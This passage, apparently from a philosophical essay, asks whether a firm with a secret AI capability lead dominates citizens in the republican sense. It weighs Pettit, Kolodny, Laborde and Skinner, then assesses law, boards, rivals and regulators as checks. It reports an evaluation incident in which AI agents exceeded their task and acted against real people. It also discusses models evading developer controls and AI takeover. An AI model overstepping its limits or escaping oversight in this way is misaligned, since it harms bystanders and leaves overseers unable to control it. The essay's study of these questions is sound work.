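Simpson sets out a test that Kolodny once proposed for republicans to use but did not endorse himself. An agent has the power to interfere with someone if the interference would happen once the agent decided on it, with everything else, including what everyone else wants, kept the same as far as possible. If the model is ready, the firm in the standard case easily passes this test for poorly protected targets, since its managers need only give the order.

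An AI lead can give its holder power over citizens even if, as the engineer objects, an attack takes staff, computing and time. A landlord may need weeks of paperwork to evict a tenant, but the tenant is still subject to the landlord's power in the meantime. Preparation matters when it might fail or when someone else can refuse to help. When a run costs $50 and finishes within a working day, preparation is a small obstacle, at least for a target like the institute's simulated network.

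In a second version, the model cannot break into anything and is no more persuasive than public models, but it is very good at AI research. The firm could use it to build a dangerous model sooner than anyone else. Anthropic's Model 2 was partly a lead of this sort, since its clearest advantage was in doing the work of the company's own researchers. By Pettit's distinction, such a lead does not yet let the firm dominate anybody. The firm is an existing agent that may gain the resources to dominate, and citizens have more reason to worry the more likely that is.

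The probability that an AI lead would give its holder power over citizens may be high. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state, argues that once AI can automate AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals. It might then gain abilities in hacking, persuasion and strategy at about the same time. These claims are forecasts about systems well beyond those of 2025.

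Kolodny's test does not specify how long the agent may take, which makes some cases hard to classify. A firm that needs three years and several scientific discoveries clearly lacks the power to interfere today, but one that needs only another night of routine training is more like a master who has left his whip in the next room. Lovett and Pettit's discussion of the three masters might suggest that even this second firm does not dominate anyone, since it has yet to acquire the ability. But their reason for denying that the masters have the power is that the masters may lack a shared awareness and a strategy, and a single firm with a tested recipe lacks neither. Republicans should therefore treat a firm as already dominating people when the remaining steps are routine and under its control, and treat its lead as a risk when success depends on luck, new ideas or what other people agree to sell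 it.

### An ability nobody has looked for

A firm's model may have capabilities that nobody there has discovered. Pettit holds that a dominator must know of its means of interfering, so these capabilities do not yet give the firm the power to interfere. Similarly, someone who inherits a desk without knowing that the neighbours' house keys are in a hidden drawer does not dominate the neighbours.

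This kind of ignorance is realistic. When the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Performance was still improving at that limit, and the institute expected further gains with more tokens. A firm that tested the same model on a small budget could honestly report that it was much weaker. In the Zero Energy tests, the models also found attack routes that the institute had not meant to include.

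Taken literally, Pettit's reply to Kolodny implies that a firm that refused to test its AI would not dominate anyone until it found out what the AI could do. Kolodny raises the related problem that mere lack of awareness is hardly an external constraint on the powerful, and that their power is likely to come to light. Pettit considers the point about constraints irrelevant, presumably because awareness bears on whether an agent has the ability at all, and constraints matter only if it does. He readily accepts that such powers are likely to come to light, and takes this to mean that domination is likely to arise later.

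But Pettit's condition exempts fewer cases than this suggests, because people can often succeed at something without knowing beforehand that they can. A burglar can open an unlocked door without knowing it is unlocked, as long as he realises that the door is there and that he could try it. The owner of the desk is different, because it has never occurred to him to look for a drawer. A firm with a very capable general model is in the burglar's position. Its managers know that models of this kind can hack, and they could find out how well theirs does by telling it to try, so a lack of test results would delay them only briefly if they had hostile intentions.

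A firm that avoids testing in order to stay innocent has an even weaker case, because it suspects what it would find. The awareness condition does excuse a firm whose model has an ability so unexpected that nobody there would think of trying it, but only until somebody stumbles on it. Until then, it is possible, perhaps very probable, that the firm will come to have power over citizens.

### A lead known only to a few insiders

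If only a handful of people know about the model's abilities, but they are the managers who make the firm's decisions, little changes. A group agent forms its judgements through its decision-making structure, so the firm can know something that most of its employees do not.

If three engineers have discovered the ability and told nobody, the firm as an agent does not know about it, though the burglar argument may still apply to its managers. If the engineers can run the model without asking anyone, they dominate people themselves. They would be a capable team like the customers in the café, since each knows that the others know, and they lack only the wish to use the ability. An engineer who can run the model alone would dominate people without the other two. The people within the model's reach would then depend on the goodwill of individuals whose employer might be appalled to learn what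 they could do.

Whether an AI lead counts as power over citizens depends partly on how many people must cooperate in an attack. By Kolodny's test, a chief executive who needs fifty employees to carry out an attack cannot interfere alone if those employees would refuse. Forethought observes that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, which spreads power through society, and argues that AI able to replace those people would remove this dependence. It also warns that executives could demand exclusive access to the best systems, citing security or productivity.

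The same reasoning applies to a firm. Lovett and Pettit's jogger is protected by the difficulty of recruiting an accomplice, and until now a criminal who wanted to attack thousands of networks at once had to recruit a great many. If a model does their work, one existing agent can do what would otherwise require a team to form. A strong model therefore differs from a large skilled staff, because employees can refuse orders and a model might not. Some developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this does not remove the power of the people giving the orders if they can also retrain the model or switch off its safeguards.

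### A model the firm cannot reliably control

The versions so far assume that the model does what its users tell it to do, but current systems do not always do so. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents with internet access went beyond their task during a test of hacking ability and took sustained action against real people. The institute called it one of several such cases across the sector. It paused its highest-risk tests until it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reassessed its test design.

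A firm with an unreliable model has somewhat less power to interfere at will, because it cannot be sure that the model will attack the target it chooses. Other people are no safer as a result. If the model attacks people against the firm's wishes, the firm has not intentionally interfered with them. But Pettit's list of the powers that a state should guard against includes the power to act with "negligent indifference" to other people's interests. Managers who can connect such a model to the internet whenever they like have this power, even though they cannot predict exactly what it will do.

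The AI itself might also dominate people. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's work to argue that humans would be unfree under a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people in nearly every respect, even if it meant them well. Much work on the dangers of AI has tried to ensure that such a system would care about human welfare. Sparrow compares the best outcome of that work to being the pet of a kind owner, free to roam the house only as long as the owner allows it.

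Sparrow considers several ways the machine might avoid being a master. It might interfere only in our interests, but a benevolent dictator who did the same would still be a master. It might ask people what they want and carry it out, as a civil service carries out a parliament's decisions. People would then be free only if they could stop the machine when they disagreed with it, as citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, and writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any such attempt. Finally, its makers might guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow answers that it could still do so if it wanted to, so people would remain subject to its will, and only a machine that could not act against them would leave them free. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and adds that if its makers had misunderstood human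 interests, fixing its motives would make the mistake permanent.

The argument needs the machine to be an agent, and republicans disagree about whether it is one. Hamilton reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's view that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone. On their account, rule by algorithm could even reduce domination, provided the algorithm does not simply transmit its creators' will. Pettit's recent definition of an agent is broader. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He does not mention consciousness. An AI system that finds its own way through an unfamiliar network seems to meet this definition at least during the task, although it may have no purpose after the task ends. To dominate anyone, it would also have to meet Pettit's condition that a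 dominator is aware of its means.

Sparrow also wonders whether a machine with built-in limits on what it could want would be an agent at all. The answer makes little difference to who dominates. The machine could not dominate people if it were not an agent, and if it were an agent truly incapable of wanting to interfere, Pettit's exception for disabling inner obstacles would mean that it did not dominate them. Either way, the people who set its limits and could change them would still have power over everyone the machine could reach.

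An AI system itself could plausibly dominate citizens only under demanding conditions. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales finds it plausible that AI systems would have dominating power, used or not, if they became capable and numerous enough and humans handed them control of crucial military and economic systems. Bales notes that even then, AI systems might set up institutions that limited one another's power over humans. A model that is a year ahead and does research on its developer's computers is far from meeting these conditions.

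In the standard case, the firm is the dominator as long as its managers can decide what the model works on, keep it off the internet, retrain it or shut it down. If the model could sometimes get around these controls, people outside the firm might be subject to both the managers' power and the model's. If it escaped control altogether, the managers would be subject to its power like everyone else.

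## Domination that its victims do not know about

In most of the relationships that republicans use as examples of domination, the power is common knowledge, meaning that everyone involved knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. Slaves usually know who owns them, and their owners know that they know. The same is true of wives where the law favours husbands, and of workers whom an employer can dismiss at will. A firm with a hidden lead knows what it could do, as a dominator must, but the people subject to its power have never heard of the model.

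Pettit thinks that common awareness usually accompanies domination but is not part of it. When one person has power over another, both are likely to notice, and the weaker one is then likely to become fearful or deferential. But people can live under someone's power without noticing or minding it, so Pettit calls this connection contingent. In support, he says that someone who learns that another agent could once have interfered in their basic liberties will recognise that they were badly placed at the time, even though they didn't know it. On his view, they did not have full freedom as non-domination during that period.

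### Finding out afterwards

Suppose the previous owner of your house kept a key for a year after you moved in, never used it, and then posted it back with an apology. You would probably be dismayed. Pettit can say that if you were insecure in your own home, you were insecure all year, because the letter changed only what you knew.

But you might feel similar dismay on learning that the boiler had been leaking gas all year, and a boiler can't dominate anyone, so your dismay about the key could be about the danger. To separate danger from domination, suppose you also learn that the previous owner is scrupulously honest and would never have opened the door. If you are still somewhat dismayed, perhaps because your privacy had depended on someone else's decision, that supports Pettit's view. Reactions probably vary, and a defender of freedom as non-interference can reply that any remaining dismay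 comes from finding it hard to believe there was really no danger.

Premise 3 does not depend on settling this. It claims only that a power that would otherwise dominate people still dominates them if they do not know about it. Anyone who thinks that a kindly master's slave is unfree has little reason to make an exception for a slave who does not know he is one, such as a child whom the master brings up as one of the family. The exception would make sense only to someone who objects to slavery because of how knowing about it affects the slave. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, holds that a slave "blissfully ignorant" of his servitude is still unfree, and that a free person who wrongly believes herself a slave is still free.

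### Good reasons that nobody can know

The eyeball test depends on whether people have good reason for fear or deference. Suppose one of the firm's managers meets a schoolteacher at a party. She contradicts him about politics, enjoys the argument and goes home. He could use the firm's model to read her messages that night. She feels no fear, and given what she knows, it would be strange if she did.

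Whether the teacher passes the test depends on what counts as a good reason. A walker who is about to eat a poisonous mushroom has a good reason not to, even if it looks exactly like an edible one. If reasons can be hidden in this way, the teacher has good reason to fear the manager and fails. If a good reason must be supported by her evidence, she passes. Pettit's wording favours the first reading. He says that people with adequate security may or may not become aware of it, and that if they do, they will have no "motivating reason" for fear or deference. This suggests that people can lack a good reason for fear before they know that they lack it, and presumably they can also have one without knowing.

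The first reading fits Pettit's view about finding out afterwards, but it makes the test less useful. Part of the test's appeal is that people can apply it to their own lives, as when a worker notices that she always laughs at the boss's jokes, but the teacher has nothing to notice. An outside observer could apply the test for her only by learning what the firm's model can do, and would then already know that the firm has power over her. Laborde, following Lovett and Pettit, regards failing the test as a possible symptom of domination, not the domination itself. In the standard case, the only symptom is a reason that the teacher cannot know about.

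### What awareness adds

Several of the usual complaints about domination, such as the servility that Tacitus described, apply only when the victims know about it. In *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian*, an interview by Biały, Skinner says that nobody can be a slave for long without realising that they live at someone else's mercy. Slaves learn this from daily life, whereas citizens could remain ignorant of a model in a data centre for as long as the firm keeps quiet.

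Skinner calls a master's standing ability to interfere a "silent power", but silent power need not be secret. In one of his examples, a corporation might invest in a poorer country. It need not ask for lower taxes or weaker environmental rules, because the government knows that the investment could go elsewhere and offers them anyway. This works only because the government is aware of the corporation's power. In the standard case the firm's lead is secret, so nobody placates its managers or avoids criticising them, as people would if they knew about it.

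Domination also makes people anxious only if they know about it. Laborde, drawing on work by Alice Baderin, describes a lodger who could be evicted at any time. The lodger is anxious, avoids forming ties in the neighbourhood and keeps looking for somewhere else to live. Laborde concludes that feeling unfree makes unfreedom worse, so a slave who knows about his condition is less free than one who does not. But a lodger who wrongly believes she has a secure lease may make friends and plant a garden, and will lose more if the landlord evicts her. Similarly, people who have never heard of the model will put things in private messages that they would otherwise leave out.

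The objection to dependence on another's will in itself does not require the victims to know they are dependent. Laborde quotes Skinner's remark that people who reflect on their servitude will probably come to feel unfree, but that what makes them unfree is "the mere fact of living in subjection to arbitrary power". Premise 3 is therefore sound for anyone who makes this objection. But someone who thinks the kindly master's slave is unfree mainly because he has to watch his master's moods should doubt that citizens in the standard case are unfree.

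### Whether the power has to be public

Laborde's own definition of domination, subjection to a "robustly empowered will", creates a difficulty for premise 3. Few people can subject others by personal strength alone, so a dominator usually needs others to help or look the other way. A slave-owner can count on other owners, the courts and the neighbours, because everybody knows the rules of slavery. An opportunistic mugger in a well-governed society cannot count on such help, and Laborde does not consider the mugger a dominator. In her account, whether someone is dominated in such cases depends on "publicly known" facts about who can count on this help.

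Outsiders know nothing about the firm's model, so a strict reading of this definition would exclude the case. But public knowledge matters to Laborde mainly because it lets the powerful rely on accomplices. A firm whose model can break into most software needs few accomplices outside the firm, so it has little use for public knowledge. Laborde also sets aside corporate domination and "fantastical scenarios" of dominators with superhuman abilities, and she allows that powerful states might dominate others without any supporting rules. The standard case is closer to these exceptions than to slavery. Her treatment of muggers could still apply to the managers if the law deters them as effectively, but that depends on outside checks, not on what the victims know.

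Other theorists require the dominator to have some recognised authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Henry Richardson's view that dominators exercise an unauthorised power to change other people's rights and duties. Richardson objects that, on the standard republican view, our neighbours would dominate us merely because they might slash our tyres in the night. Someone who secretly slashes tyres interferes with the owners but does not claim authority over them. Rafeeq Hasan goes further and argues that even chattel slavery would have been "mere force" and not domination if nobody had ever regarded the slavers' power as legitimate. If either is right, the firm does not dominate anyone through its secret model, because it has not used the model to claim authority.

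Dorothea Gädeke's account of domination may give these theorists a way to condemn the lead. She holds that one individual dominates another only against a background of laws, norms and customs that give people unequal standing, and that this background can itself dominate people. A critic of the firm could argue that the rules allowing a company to own such a model and tell nobody are a background of this kind. People can know those rules without knowing about the model. But the complaint would then be about the rules, so it would apply equally to a country with the same rules where no firm had yet built such a model.

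These accounts may exclude too many cases. If domination requires legitimacy, a gang that terrorises a town without anyone's approval does not dominate it, as Hasan accepts. Many people would reject the requirement for this reason. Republicans in Pettit's tradition can count both the gang and the patriarch as dominators, but they then have to explain why not every neighbour with a knife is one.

### Kolodny's alternative

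Kolodny replaces domination with subordination, an idea that depends much more on what people know. Subordination means being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. He thinks it is the central wrong in slavery and caste, and that every person has a claim against it. He suggests that our dislike of it descends from the pecking orders of other social animals, which language and self-consciousness have transformed.

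Pettit's summary of Kolodny's account distinguishes three ways in which one person can be placed above another. The first is having power over the other person. The second is having more power than the other in some separate matter, such as influence over how third parties behave. The third is receiving more respect, courtesy or willing service than others for no good reason. Such a difference subordinates people only if it registers with those involved, which can happen in any of these ways:

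1. The stronger person exercises the power.
2. The stronger person endorses having it, for example by welcoming it, accepting placating gifts, or wanting others to be submissive or admiring because of it.
3. The weaker person submits, by fearing how the power might be used, by feeling grateful that it has not been, or by acting out such feelings, sincerely or not.

Kolodny holds that a mistaken belief in someone's greater power is enough for subordination. He also holds that subordination arises only between natural persons in "genuine relationships", and that ranking an individual below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. Even between people in such relationships, he thinks inequalities of power are objectionable only when "untempered". An inequality is tempered if it is brief, confined to certain settings, easy to escape or governed by egalitarian rules, or if the parties are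 equals at a deeper level.

On this account, the firm's hidden lead subordinates nobody. The firm is not a natural person, its managers have no relationship with most of the people the model could reach, and those people have noticed nothing. The schoolteacher at the party is the nearest to an exception, because she has met a manager. If he privately enjoyed knowing what he could do to her, he would be welcoming his power, which is one of Kolodny's forms of endorsement. If Kolodny requires the weaker person to notice the endorsement, as Pettit reads him, the manager's private satisfaction would not subordinate her. Without that requirement, subordination could be as secret as domination, and Kolodny's view would differ less from Pettit's.

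Disclosure could change the verdict. Kolodny says citizens can be subordinated to the state's officials, though not to the state itself, because behind its robes and badges are "other people". The same reasoning should apply to a company's managers. If people learned about the model and began to worry about what the managers might do with it, their worry would count as submission. A lead that lasted only a year might be tempered by its brevity, but not by ease of escape. Kolodny would also have to explain how reading about strangers in a newspaper creates a genuine relationship with them. Officials have such a relationship with citizens through their authority over them.

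The two theories also disagree about bluffing. If one firm has a powerful secret model, and another has an ordinary model but is widely believed when it boasts that it can break into anything, Kolodny can condemn the second firm's managers, because people believe in their power and submit to it. On his account, the first firm subordinates no one. For Pettit, the first firm dominates people, while the second can interfere with them by making credible threats but cannot break into their computers.

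### Pettit's reply

Pettit rejects Kolodny's claim that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" refer to inferiority. He argues that, in both etymology and ordinary use, a master is someone with power over others. Masters also rank above their slaves, but presumably because people know about that power. The slaves' more pressing complaint is that they are vulnerable to it. He accepts, however, that slavery and caste are wrong in so many ways that they are poor evidence for choosing between the theories. Pettit therefore treats non-domination and non-subordination as separate ideals with different attractions.

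Pettit also argues that subordination is too easy to remove, because if it depends on attitudes, either side can end it by changing theirs. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora's husband Torvald has power over her under the law and culture of the time. Pettit says that if subordination is her problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely good-willed, perhaps even regretting his legal power. The theory could also imply that Nora has a duty to be defiant and is to blame if she is not.

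The first half of this objection overstates the case. On Pettit's own summary, Nora's submission is enough for subordination whatever Torvald does, so his good will does not end her subordination if she is anxious or grateful. But this strengthens the second half. If Torvald neither exercises nor endorses his power, a change in Nora's feelings can end her subordination while he keeps all of that power. Under the same conditions, people who feel nothing because they do not know about the power are not subordinated either. On Kolodny's theory, therefore, well-meaning managers who kept their model secret would subordinate nobody, but the same managers might subordinate anyone who was frightened if they announced it.

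This is a strange result, but Kolodny does not have to call the secret harmless. He concedes that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, though he finds inferiority more clearly objectionable. But he cannot easily use inferiority to explain the complaint of someone who learns only afterwards that a stranger had power over them. By then the stranger may have given up the power, so that no hierarchy exists, and the person noticed none while the stranger had power. Pettit's theory explains the complaint directly, though Kolodny's better explains why known domination is so much more humiliating than unknown domination.

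### Secret surveillance

Republicans can point to state surveillance as a real example of power that its subjects did not know about. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed that the American and British secret services had been collecting communications on a vast scale. William Hague, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that people who had done nothing wrong had nothing to fear. Skinner discussed this claim in an interview with Richard Marshall.

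Skinner thought that the critics had relied too heavily on privacy. He said that someone who reads his emails without his knowledge violates his liberty as well as his privacy, and that his liberty is violated even if someone merely has the power to read them. He also said that to be free, people must have "no fear that there could be interference". Taken literally, this would mean that anyone who had never heard of the programmes was free. His remark about emails rules that out, so he must mean that people need to have no grounds for fear.

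The comparison only partly supports premise 3. The intelligence services were already collecting people's communications, and many who object are objecting to the collection itself. The firm in the standard case has read nothing, so it resembles only the part of Skinner's example in which someone could read his emails but has not, and intuitions about that part are weaker. The comparison does show that people can accept "I was not free from this, and I did not know" as an ordinary complaint about political power, without relying on the example of a slave and a master.

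Skinner also says that the situation becomes "much worse" once people know about the power, because they keep quiet when they are unsure what will happen to them if they say certain things. He adds that even liberals should count this loss of free expression as a loss of liberty. Together with Laborde's claim that awareness makes unfreedom worse, this suggests that exposing a secret power can leave people less free than before.

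Yet if a democracy must have surveillance, Skinner wants people to know in advance exactly which activities it covers, why, and what penalties may follow. He also wants the bodies that carry it out to answer to Parliament and not only to the government. People who know only that the state may be watching have to guess what they can safely say, but if they know that it monitors a particular kind of transaction for a particular purpose, they can speak freely about everything else.

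That difference helps with partly known leads, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Outsiders know enough to be uneasy but may not know enough to protect themselves or to propose a sensible rule. Whether many of them have become more guarded is an empirical question that Skinner's argument cannot settle. If they have, they experience some of the felt effects of domination that the standard case excludes. Laborde calls a belief warranted when it fits a person's evidence and that evidence is true. A fear based on an accurate report about a powerful internal model can therefore be warranted, but a fear based on a false rumour is not, even if it fits the reader's evidence. Laborde uses warranted belief to measure unfreedom only where it is uncertain whether would-be attackers would find allies, so it cannot show that people who have no evidence about a hidden model are free.

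### Less fear and fewer remedies

Secrecy spares people the fear and self-censorship that Skinner describes, but it also prevents them from doing anything about the power. Pettit lists ways people can protect themselves against private domination, such as going to court, filing for divorce or organising a strike. They can resist the state by suing, protesting or speaking to the press. A wife who fears her husband can use at least some of these protections. The schoolteacher who argued with the manager cannot, because she does not know the power exists. She will not take simple precautions either, such as keeping a sensitive conversation off her phone.

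Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which protect people who do not know they have them. A law that effectively stopped the firm from using its model against people would protect the teacher in this way. But secrecy undermines protections that someone outside the firm has to start, such as a lawsuit or a campaign for a new law. In Laborde's examples, the people at risk usually know more about the danger than anyone else, because they have experienced it and passed on what they learned. Black American parents, for instance, teach their children how to behave around the police. The hidden model's potential victims have no such experience to share, and everyone who understands the danger works for the firm.

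A hidden lead can leave people more dominated than a known one while troubling them less, because people who don't know about the power can't resist its use. Whether they would be better off knowing depends on what they could do about it. Villagers with no allies and nowhere to go would gain only fear from learning that a distant empire could destroy them. Citizens with courts, newspapers and elections would have a chance to respond, though disclosure alone may not end the domination.

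A firm might say that it kept quiet to avoid frightening people. It may be sincere, and it may even be right that an announcement would cause more distress than the model ever will. But a master could give the same reason for never telling a slave child that they are a slave. The silence spares the child distress and also spares the master any argument about whether the child should be free. The firm's reason is more convincing if it has told someone who can act for the public, such as a regulator or a court, but in the standard case it has told nobody.

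## What would count as a check on the firm

The firm in the standard case has told nobody about its model, but it is still subject to the law. Breaking into computers is a crime, the managers can go to prison, employees can talk, and other companies are trying to catch up. According to premise 4, nothing outside the firm controls its power despite this. Whether that is true depends on what counts as control, and republicans disagree about that.

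### Self-restraint and outside checks

Suppose the managers resolve in writing never to use the model against outsiders, and lock the unrestricted version behind two passwords, both of which they keep. They can still unlock it if they change their minds. But if a judge keeps the second password, they cannot use the model to attack anyone without the judge's agreement. The managers may mean equally well in both cases, and the chance of an attack may be tiny in both. Republicans discount self-restraint because it fails when the powerful want to harm people, which is the one situation where people need protection. Pettit says it is not enough that the powerful "happen to be goodwilled".

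On Pettit's account, an outside check can work in three ways. It can remove the option of interfering, as when a court makes the firm delete the model. It can replace the option with a worse one, as when a penalty means the firm can still break into someone's email but risks prosecution if it does. Or it can keep the managers from ever seriously considering the option.

The third way is hard to distinguish from goodwill. Few pharmacists think of poisoning a customer they dislike, partly because they are decent people and partly because everyone around them would be horrified. Only the second reason is an outside check, since it would still restrain a pharmacist who stopped being decent. Pettit accepts that fear of disgrace can restrain the powerful in this way, but people can shun only those whose conduct they might discover. In the standard case, where nobody outside knows about the model,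 norms restrain the managers mainly to the extent that the managers have absorbed them, which makes the restraint a matter of goodwill.

### Known rules or shared control

Frank Lovett's standard for a check is less demanding than Pettit's. In a 2010 book he argued that power is arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, do not constrain it from outside. It does not matter to him who made the rules. Pettit also requires that the people affected share control over the interference.

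Suppose an unelected ruler decrees that AI companies may read the messages of anyone who owes taxes, and nobody else's, and punishes every breach. On Lovett's view, the companies dominate hardly anyone, because everybody knows what the companies may do and the companies cannot do more. Tax debtors may object that the rule is unjust, but that is a different complaint from being dominated. For Pettit, the debtors are still subject to a will they do not control, though it is now the ruler's more than the companies'.

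Lovett's test is easier to apply, and it explains why people value predictable treatment even from authorities they did not choose. But under his test, a law excluding a religious minority from certain trades need not involve domination if the courts apply it faithfully. Pettit avoids this result but has to explain how one vote among millions gives anyone control. He answers with the "tough-luck test": someone who loses out from a public decision, such as one to build a prison near their home, should have good reason to think it was bad luck and not the result of officials' hostility or indifference. Elections, independent courts, a free press and laws that apply to everyone are supposed to provide that reason.

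The two views agree about the standard firm wherever the law fails to restrain it, because an ineffective rule meets neither view's standard. As a remedy, Lovett could accept an inspector who enforced a published rule, while Pettit would also ask whom the inspector answered to.

### Deterrence and impunity

The firm can argue that the law checks it, just as police and courts usually keep a burglar's neighbours from being at the burglar's mercy. How far the law checks the firm depends on the penalty and the chance of being caught. Suppose an attack would bring the firm $10 million and a conviction would cost it $500 million. If the firm cared only about money, the attack would pay whenever the chance of conviction was below 2%. A capability lead can lower that chance without changing the penalty.

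This calculation predicts what a firm with ordinary motives would do. Republicans also want protection against a firm with worse ones, such as a chief executive who hates a journalist and does not care about the consequences. No law can guarantee that it will deter such a person, but it can deny them impunity, the ability to interfere and suffer nothing for it. A serious prospect of prison removes that ability, even from someone reckless enough to accept prison, but a severe sentence on paper does not if the firm can avoid detection.

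Some kinds of attack are more likely to be detected than others. A bank that loses money will notice and call the police. Someone whose messages the firm silently copies may never notice, so the police get no complaint to investigate. Even if the victim finds out, investigators have little reason to suspect a company that, as far as they know, has no model capable of the attack. Criminal law is an even weaker check on persuasion, because much of it is legal. Lying to change someone's view of a tax policy usually isn't a crime, although lying to get their money is fraud.

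The firm is also more exposed than an anonymous gang, because it has an address, assets, computer logs and staff whom a court can question. There is little direct evidence about whether a strong model can attack without leaving traces. The AI Security Institute tested models on networks that nobody was monitoring, so its results show only that models can get in. A firm with a year's lead would probably hide its traces better than the public models of its day could, and its victims would be searching with weaker tools. The claim that the firm could act with impunity is plausible for quiet intrusions into ordinary people's accounts and doubtful for large thefts, but it is not yet proven for either.

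Tort law lets victims sue for compensation, which adds to what a firm pays if it is caught, and it covers some carelessness that is not a crime. It does not check an unused lead, because nobody has suffered a loss to sue over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as wanting any new AI law to leave existing liability intact, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit by showing that it had followed the regulations. Amodei says liability is not enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that a company's incentives to avoid lawsuits do not match what safety requires.

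### Restraints that start inside the company

A written safety policy restrains a firm more than good intentions do, because employees can point to it and managers would have to break it knowingly. Applying the policy can also produce unwelcome findings. According to Axios, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which disclosed Model 2, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. But the company chose the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the policy. Publishing a policy lets outsiders complain when the company breaks it, but in the standard case they could not, because the way the company applies the policy to a secret model is also secret.

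Companies can also make joint promises. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, "morally binding" agreement that leaders of the main AI companies signed in September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also setting up a body to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' system works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, while the AI body has no such overseer. Its members could still expose one another's lapses, but no one would inspect a member that wanted to hide a model or penalize it for doing so.

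Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has more faith in setting an example. When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell those companies why, and he reports that the companies soon take an interest in the practice. This may well improve practices that applicants can see, but applicants can't turn down a job over a model they don't know exists.

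A board of directors is an outside check on the chief executive, whom it can dismiss, but not on the firm, because the board's decisions are the firm's decisions. A vigilant board reduces the domination if the worry is that one manager will use the model for private ends. But if the worry is that the firm as a whole could turn against outsiders, the board would take part in that decision. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally commits it to a purpose beyond profit, but a citizen who distrusted its directors would still have no vote on who they were.

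Employees are a more promising restraint, because they can leak information. More than two dozen people talked to Axios for its November 2026 story about unreleased models, and managers who know that people may talk have reason to be careful. But employees can only report what they know, and firms can limit that knowledge to a few people, who may fear for their jobs. Without legal protection for whistleblowers and an office with the power to act on their reports, citizens would depend on the courage of a few strangers. That is better than depending on the managers alone, since both groups would have to fail, but citizens would still depend on someone's goodwill.

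### Rivals

Other AI companies limit how long the firm's lead lasts, and they might also detect an attack or sell people better defences. But they want to overtake the firm, which gives them no particular reason to protect the people it could attack. A rival that caught up could hack the same people, so citizens might end up exposed to two companies instead of one.

Competition protects customers, who can leave for another supplier, but not people who never became customers. It also weakens restraint, as Amodei says when he warns of a commercial race to the bottom. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and adds that Amodei's company was then winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf therefore asks why the industry should police itself at all.

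### A regulator with inspectors

Inspectors would change the standard case more than any of the restraints discussed so far. A regulator that could enter the firm, examine its computers, question its staff and order it to stop would make secret use of the model much riskier for the managers. Such a regulator would also satisfy Lovett, provided the rules were public and the inspectors enforced them reliably.

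Anyone checking the firm would first have to know there was something to inspect. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish their safety frameworks and documents on the capabilities and risks of their frontier models. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported risk assessments for commercially released models. But a duty that begins at release would not cover the standard firm, which keeps its model secret. The duty to report would have to begin when a model reached a set level of ability, or when staff began to use it.

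Inspectors would also need ways to measure what they found. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework whose most important requirements include severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. It finds that these rely on methods that do not yet exist, and that there is no established profession of certified assessors. Inspectors who had to ask the firm's engineers whether its model was dangerous would depend on the firm's goodwill, which inspection is meant to make unnecessary. They could still do simpler things, such as checking logs to see what the model had been used for, which is a large part of inspecting a power that nobody has yet used.

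Finally, a regulator may not be trying to protect the public. In September 2026, Austin reports, President Trump warned the AI companies that slowing down could bring criminal and regulatory action against them. The morning after the Accord, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, revealed an investigation of several companies that had signed it. Days later he joined the president's task force for dealing with the same companies. An FTC official said America needed to win the race "absolutely".

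Austin suspects that the government kept the threat of enforcement in reserve for use against coordination it disliked. If so, the companies were themselves under the government's uncontrolled power, and this did little for citizens. An official who can punish a company at will may use that ability to make it more careful, to make it move faster, or to obtain favours. Republicans want a check that citizens can count on, so it has to bind the official as well as the firm.

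### Does disclosure end domination?

If the firm published a full description of its model, it could still do everything it can do now. Similarly, a landlord who tells tenants that he can evict them at will has not protected them from eviction. The announcement might even make matters worse, since Skinner argues that people watch what they say when they know someone has power over them. On this view, powerful companies offer transparency in place of outside control because it constrains them less.

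However, almost every check described above requires someone outside the firm to know about its capabilities. Legislators cannot regulate a kind of model they believe to be years away. Police do not question a company they have no reason to suspect, and voters do not ask candidates about it. Disclosure would also reduce the firm's power slightly, even before anyone passed a law. If people knew its model could carry out a certain kind of attack, the firm would be an obvious suspect whenever one occurred. It would be more likely to be caught, so interfering would be riskier.

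What the firm discloses also matters. Announcing that it has a model that can break into most software doesn't enable anyone to remove that ability. But if the firm tells a web browser's maker about a particular flaw, the maker can fix it, and then neither the firm nor anyone else can use it. Disclosing a flaw to someone who can fix it therefore removes an option, which most laws don't do.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

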